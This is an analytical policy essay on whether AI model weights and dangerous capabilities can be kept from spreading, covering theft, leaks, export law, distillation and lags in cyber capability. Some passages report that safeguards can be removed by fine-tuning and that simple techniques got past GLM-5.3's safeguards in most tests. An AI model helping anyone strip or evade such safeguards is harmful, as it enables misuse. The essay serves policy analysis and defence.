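Most people would pay a company to run K3 for them. On the day of its release, seven companies offered it through OpenRouter, mostly at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The cost of hardware therefore hardly limits who can use K3, although it does limit who can run it privately.

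### Keeping weights from getting out

A state can try to stop a rival from producing the weights at all, mainly by withholding chips. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2025 US rule, would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for almost ten months if they ran at 40% of their top speed. Few organisations can afford that, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

But American chip controls did not stop Moonshot from training K3. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used. It reports that new methods made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, its earlier model. That would make up for losing 60% of its computing power.

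Developers have to protect model weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal them and five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs, and the fifth a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo's team thought reaching the fifth level would take years of further work.

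In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures, meant mainly to stop non-state attackers, roughly RAND's third level. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This hinders a thief more than ordinary users, because a model's answers are short and a thief has to copy the whole file. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file as large as K3 would take two weeks, which gives the company time to notice. However, a company's description of its own security is weak evidence that it works, and companies have little reason to publicise a theft.

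A rival may also be able to distill the model instead of obtaining its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers distilled American models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic made distillation harder in October 2026 by stopping users from editing a conversation's history.

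Leaks are a different problem because the leaker already has permission to see the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

The smallest LLaMA model had about 7 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights took up about 3.5 gigabytes, and within days a programmer had it running on a laptop. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public in July 2023.

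In January 2024 the French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

The number of people with access matters a great deal. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking the weights, and they act independently, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person with access to a model's weights independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 people and over 99% with 1,000. The 0.5% is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why a developer can't share weights with a large research community and expect them to stay within it.

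### After release

A developer can stop offering model weights it has released, but it can't delete other people's copies (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). People can also change the weights by training them further, which is called fine-tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from one of the most capable Chinese models would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. *Beyond the Binary* cites evidence that fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident.

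Licence terms do little to restrict the spread or use of model weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. That may work against a large cloud company that Moonshot can sue, but it won't stop criminals.

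A state can also put pressure on the sites that distribute weights. Many developers use Hugging Face, an American company subject to US law. But Moonshot also distributes K3 through the Chinese site ModelScope, and LLaMA spread through file sharing between users, which had no central site to close. Many companies would probably stop using a model if Hugging Face removed it, but a determined attacker would download it elsewhere.

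The last place to intervene is the machines that run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because, unlike files, they are scarce and hard to copy.

The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips was not designed to stop anyone from running a single model. A server with eight B300 chips scores perhaps half a million units on the rule's scale, so a Chinese company could rent more than 20 such servers before reaching the limit of 12 million. K3 can also run without American hardware, since Huawei announced on the day of the model's release that its own chips would support it.

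Controls on chips can still limit how many copies of a model run at once. That matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together, but much less if one copy can do the harm.

### The rule the US never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included what would have been the first US export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

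According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, exporters would have needed a licence to send model weights to any destination. Officials would normally have granted it for 17 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refused it for other countries. But companies based in the United States or a partner country could have moved weights to their own operations in most other countries without a licence. The main exceptions were China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

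*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) adds that the rule would have set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. It would also have applied to some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology.

The rule was much less strict about foreign employees than the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the rule, an American developer would not have needed a licence to give its permanent foreign employees access to weights, whereas the directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from even using the models.

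The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If the best open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence. A company could also have trained the open-weight model further in private, and would have needed a licence for the result only if the extra training took more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the original total.

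This was a sensible way to account for foreign availability, which officials could ignore under the old encryption rules. But it also let foreign developers weaken the American rule. Each time a Chinese company published a more powerful model, the United States would have lost control over some of its closed models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

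### The exemption for published information

The exemption for open weights followed from the general principle that US export regulations usually don't apply to software or technical information that its owner has published. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to an engineer in Shenzhen, but not to publish them.

US export controls exempt published information because they can't do much about information that anyone can download. The exemption also protects scientists, who would otherwise have to check whether foreigners might read their papers. The government could exclude model weights from the exemption, as it did with encryption code in the 1990s.

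US law also requires regulators who restrict an emerging technology to consider its development abroad, the control's effect on American development, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, applies this test and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. K3 supports that conclusion for models no better than those already available for download. The case for controlling a model well ahead of every published one is stronger, because foreigners could not download an equivalent.

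### Are weights speech?

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The encryption cases gave source code some protection as speech, but they did not concern AI weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody writes or reads trillions of weights by hand. Most people download weights to run the model, so a court could treat publishing them more like distributing a machine than like publishing a book. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them and check the research. Requiring official permission before publication would look a lot like the prior restraint at issue in *Bernstein*.

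Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict them. Under the test in *Junger*, it would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. This would be difficult if people could already download an equally dangerous Chinese model. Foreign availability could therefore determine whether a restriction is constitutional, as well as whether it works.

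Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether the Constitution requires them. The safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel found missing, such as firm deadlines and judicial review, would be an obvious starting point. They would slow licensing but make the system less likely to be struck down in court.

### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

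American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative with comparable performance at the price customers wanted.

In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban, covering all AI models going to or coming from China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposed controls on open models, arguing that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and that foreigners could still get the weights by theft or through intermediaries. Instead, it recommended assessing each model and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones.

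By summer 2026 some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in response to alleged distillation of American models. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against restricting open weights too early. 张 reports that 133 organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had signed it within four days. Anthropic had not signed it. Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open-weight models.

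The US administration apparently left open-weight models out of its new voluntary safety reviews. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this was a mistake and that the government should test all highly capable models, including Chinese ones, and ban those that fail. MacCarthy accepts that people can remove safeguards from open models, but argues that they can do the same to closed ones through fine-tuning or distillation.

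That comparison understates the difference, because the provider of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and close the accounts of users who misuse it, while nobody can do that for an open-weight model on someone's own server. A test of an open-weight model should therefore cover what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

MacCarthy also argued that a ban could be enforced, because people would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers. A ban could keep a dangerous model out of most American products, but people abroad could still use foreign sites and servers. MacCarthy acknowledged this gap and proposed cooperating with China to close it.

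Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that open models help defensive tools spread and that export controls should end if they don't achieve their aims. Open models do benefit defenders, since a hospital or small company can run one on its own machines without sending private data to anyone else. But attackers get the same model, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* doesn't show which side benefits more from any particular release.

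According to Zhou, by mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and had put no company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Restrictions on government purchases had become one of the main alternatives to a ban. The Entity List does little to restrict published weights. Zhipu, a Chinese company already on the list, still released a powerful open-weight model in 2026.

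In November the administration was considering a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It reports that officials hoped to discourage companies from using these models without angering industry or Beijing.

The House committees' report came out two days later. Its recommendations included building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, and punishing illicit distillation. The committees compared Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. Congress set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment from American networks. Models may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

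These proposals have two aims. If the aim is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese models, a ban could work even if some companies evaded it, because most would comply to avoid legal risk. But a ban would raise their costs unless they had a good substitute, so an American alternative would probably make any restriction much easier to sustain. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, a ban on American use would do little, since attackers are the least likely to obey it.

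### How weights compare with encryption

People often compare controls on weights with the failed attempt to control encryption. The comparison fits published weights much better than secret ones.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to control | Short programs based on public mathematics | Secret files of up to several terabytes |
| Who could recreate it | A skilled programmer | A few organisations with thousands of chips |
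| What a user needs | An ordinary computer | An expensive server or a hosting company |
| How quickly it becomes outdated | A good cipher can last for decades | Better models often appear within months |
| What happens after publication | Anyone can copy it, and nobody can recall it | The same |

In the 1990s, protesters printed a working encryption program on T-shirts. PGP, another encryption program, took more than 6,000 pages, which volunteers could still scan. At 3,000 characters a page, the weights of the AI model K3 would fill about 500 million pages. That is too many to smuggle out in print, but the weights could still be carried out on a portable drive.

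The more important difference between PGP and K3's weights is who could recreate them. If every copy of PGP had disappeared, programmers could have written a replacement from published papers, but replacing K3's weights would take another huge training run. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore has a real chance of limiting who can use the model, a chance the US government never had with public encryption methods.

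But other developers can train similar models, and only one of them has to publish its weights. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, compared with 88.0 for Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic had kept secret. Fable 5 did better on many of the other tests, and its safeguards sometimes passed tasks to a weaker model, which may have lowered its scores. Even so, less than two months after Fable 5's release, K3 came close enough to replace it for many uses.

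The need for expensive hardware also becomes less of a barrier as smaller models improve. A state that relies on this barrier has to keep checking how good a model people can run on the computers they already own.

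## How long can a dangerous AI capability be kept from spreading?

A model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. Other developers can train their own model with the same ability, distil it from the first model's answers, or wait until the cost falls within their budget. Hacking is the best-documented case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic kept the weights private and gave access only to selected organisations. By about the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that wrote exploits almost as well on one test.

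### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used that score and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at three months. The true gap is probably larger, because companies have stronger closed models they haven't released.

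*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

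A model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were released on 27 July, scored about as well as Fable 5 on one set of programming tasks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI centre, found that K3 was much worse at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 did better in a simulated network attack, completing all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

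A month later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, and the evidence on its cyber capabilities conflicts. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimates that it matches the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Barry's estimate combines many tests, so GLM-5.3 may be better at this task than at others.

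Moonshot then caught up on network attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). K3's weights were already public, so another well-equipped group could in principle have done the same.

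| Open-weight model | Weights published | What it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | January to May 2026 | Closed models' general ability (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Closed models' hacking ability (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Closed models on a hacking index (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Mythos Preview at writing exploits (Blanco) | Just under 5 months |
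| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Mythos 5 at attacking networks (AISI) | About 5 months |

These lags are fairly similar, although the tests differ. Even if the lag stays the same, the risk can grow, because the models that anyone can download keep getting more capable.

### How quickly does the cost fall?

A group that can't download a capable model could train one after the cost has fallen far enough. If reaching a fixed capability costs C today, the group has a budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year, the wait in years is

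t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in about 2.6 years (ln(100) / ln(6)). The table shows how much this time depends on the rate.

| Budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Sixfold | Tenfold |
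|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

The calculation assumes the group can hire people who know the latest methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret. Cheaper chips would shorten the group's wait.

Open-weight models trail by only about five months, mainly because the companies that publish them have much more than $10 million to spend. If training costs fall sixfold a year, we would expect a developer with roughly a third to a half of the leader's budget to lag by four to seven months. Once such a company publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability without paying for the training. The 2.6-year delay would apply only if no well-funded developer released a comparable model and nobody stole one.

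Some developers have also caught up faster than the formula predicts. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Moonshot used an estimated one-eleventh of the computing power. If the computing power needed for a given score falls sixfold each year, a reduction that large should take about 16 months. The true reduction may have been smaller, because the estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative and open-weight models like Kimi K2.5 tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Distillation may also have helped Moonshot catch up.

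Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year. A control that relies on watching large data centres would therefore stop working against a given capability soon after it appeared. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, which would deter very few criminals.

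### What distillation adds

Distillation saves a developer much of the trial and error of training. Normally a model has to attempt a hard programming task many times before it finds a solution worth learning from. A developer with access to a stronger model can instead ask it for thousands of worked solutions and train its own model on those.

This can be very cheap. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to fraudulent accounts run by Chinese companies. If each exchange produced a 2,000-token answer at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000. The answer length and price are guesses, but the total would have to be more than a hundred times higher to reach a tenth of $1 billion.

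However, a distiller can learn only from the answers it gets from the stronger model, so safeguards that block requests for exploits also keep exploits out of the distiller's training data. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so weak at writing exploits, which would fit K3's uneven results. But GLM-5.3 had largely closed the gap a month later, so if the safeguards slowed Chinese developers down, they did not do so for long.

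Restricting Mythos Preview did not visibly lengthen the lag either. Zhipu could not simply open an account and query it, yet a Zhipu model matched it on one exploit test in under five months. But this episode doesn't show what would happen if every leading company restricted its best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and developers could buy access to it. AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

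### When one success is enough

A censor can tolerate some leaks, but a single one can defeat a control on a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that 200 groups want such a capability, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it despite the controls. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

To bring this down to 10%, each group's chance would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

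Real attempts are rarely independent. If every group is waiting for the same company to publish its weights, the chance that any of them succeeds is lower than 87%, but they would all succeed at once. The 87% is also only the chance that someone gets the capability. A group that wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and skilled people, and the police have other chances to stop it.

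Inconvenience would also help less here than it helps a censor, because people planning mass murder are unlikely to give up just because a model is awkward to install. Ordinary criminals may be easier to deter, so an imperfect control could still reduce fraud and minor break-ins without doing much to prevent the worst attacks.

### What did the head start buy?

A delay is useful if defenders can use the time. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It found less evidence that the model was better in practice at finding flaws.

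*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, reports that the programme's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. April's total was about 14 times its average monthly rate over that period.

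Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and to much better techniques for using them, so Mythos Preview was only part of the cause. The number of bugs also doesn't show how many an attacker would have found. Still, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights were public, which is the clearest evidence that a short delay can be useful. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

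But when a developer fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find it, then attack people who haven't updated yet. This used to take scarce experts a long time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned eight of them into working exploits without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

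Open-weight models can now write working exploits too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent Firefox releases. The attacks used flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its public code but not yet in the version people had installed. Each attack cost about $1,000 and could have let a website read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded the page. A company that fixes hundreds of flaws at once therefore needs to get the fixes to its users quickly.

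The value of a five-month delay depends on how quickly vulnerable machines get fixed. If half of the remaining machines get a fix each month, only 3% are still exposed after five months. If fixing half of them takes six months, 56% are still exposed. These rates are invented, but real ones also differ. Browsers usually update themselves, while a hospital may run the same scanner software for years.

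Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is only weak evidence, because little more than a month had passed and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The early fixes may also have prevented some attacks. Other attackers were already using similar tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

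Zhipu also staged its release, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to update most of the world's computers. Zhipu did less to prevent misuse after the release. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards anyway.

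### Rules that get in defenders' way

Controls can also take tools and information away from defenders, as governments discovered when they tried to restrict spyware. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that had covered encryption in the 1990s, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They were targeting companies such as Italy's Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher, whose products governments had used against dissidents.

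The members defined intrusion software roughly as software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command such software, and the technical information needed to develop it, though not the software itself. But someone who finds a flaw in a program usually has to explain to its maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation might count as controlled information.

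When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, hundreds of companies and researchers objected. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to continue its normal security work. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Japan that paid researchers to demonstrate flaws in phones, citing the difficulty of complying with the rules. The department abandoned the draft and reopened talks with the other Wassenaar members.

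In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that their export controls on intrusion software would not cover information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States put its own rule into force in March 2022, with broad exceptions for defenders, more than eight years after the members first agreed to the controls.

It is less clear how much the controls hindered the spyware companies. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew most of it a year later. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, allegedly using a Bulgarian company to disguise the sale. Intellexa, a spyware group founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, operated through companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. This doesn't prove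 that export rules drove companies abroad, since they choose where to operate for many reasons. But a seller can clearly look for a country that scrutinises exports less, while a security researcher reporting a flaw to a company in California can't avoid American rules so easily.

Export controls create a similar problem in biology. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best experts are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that showing a British colleague a model's description of how to make a dangerous toxin may legally count as an export (a "deemed export"). Companies often want to finish testing within weeks, but getting permission can take a month or more, so they may leave out foreign experts or test less thoroughly.

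The rules are looser than that example may suggest. Testers often don't need a licence to share information controlled by the Commerce Department with people from 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military technology are much stricter. Bloomfield and colleagues don't cite any test that a company cancelled because of the rules, but OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing. OpenAI would benefit from looser rules, though it had little reason to invent this problem.

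Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the controls encourage companies to test their models in advance, since a company could be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners. They recommend an exemption for approved testers, with staff screening and records that officials can inspect. The Wassenaar members took four years to agree on their exemption for security researchers, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that time.

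### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

The case for delay is strongest where defenders can fix a problem permanently. If Mozilla removes a flaw, it stays removed even after attackers get better tools. And if open-weight models stay five months behind closed ones, defenders with early access to each new closed model will keep getting better tools five months before most attackers do, without having to keep any single capability secret for years.

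A short delay also lets governments and companies learn what a model can do while they can still withdraw it. Uren (2026) argued that June that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. A month later, the best open-weight model failed to take full control in any of the 41 exploit tests. Giving up on delay in June would have lost at least two useful months.

The argument against giving defenders a head start is that most of them never get it. Anthropic chose large and important organisations, while small companies, schools and hospitals had to wait for other people's fixes. Open-weight models help these smaller defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an attack, but it also quotes a critic who points out that a ransomware gang can change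 tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

A government that relies on delay may also neglect defences that would still work after the capability spreads. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that AI is becoming less like uranium and more like malware, so governments should concentrate on making systems harder to attack and on monitoring how people use models. This argument is convincing for most hacking but less so for a capability that could kill millions of people, because monitoring can't cover a model on someone's own computer and even one failure would be unacceptable.

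Biology is the hardest case. Companies that make DNA to order can fairly quickly update the software they use to screen for dangerous sequences, and researchers from several countries recently helped fix weaknesses in it. But developing, making and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than five months. Biological defences therefore need a longer delay than software defences do, and recent experience gives little reason to expect one while well-funded companies keep publishing their models.

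How long a dangerous capability can be kept from spreading now depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, which American rules can't stop from publishing their models' weights. Sharma (2026) relays reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its own companies' most advanced models. If it adopts them and no other country's developers publish comparable models, small groups might have to wait years for a new capability instead of months. Distillation and theft would then matter much more, because they would be the quickest ways left to get it.
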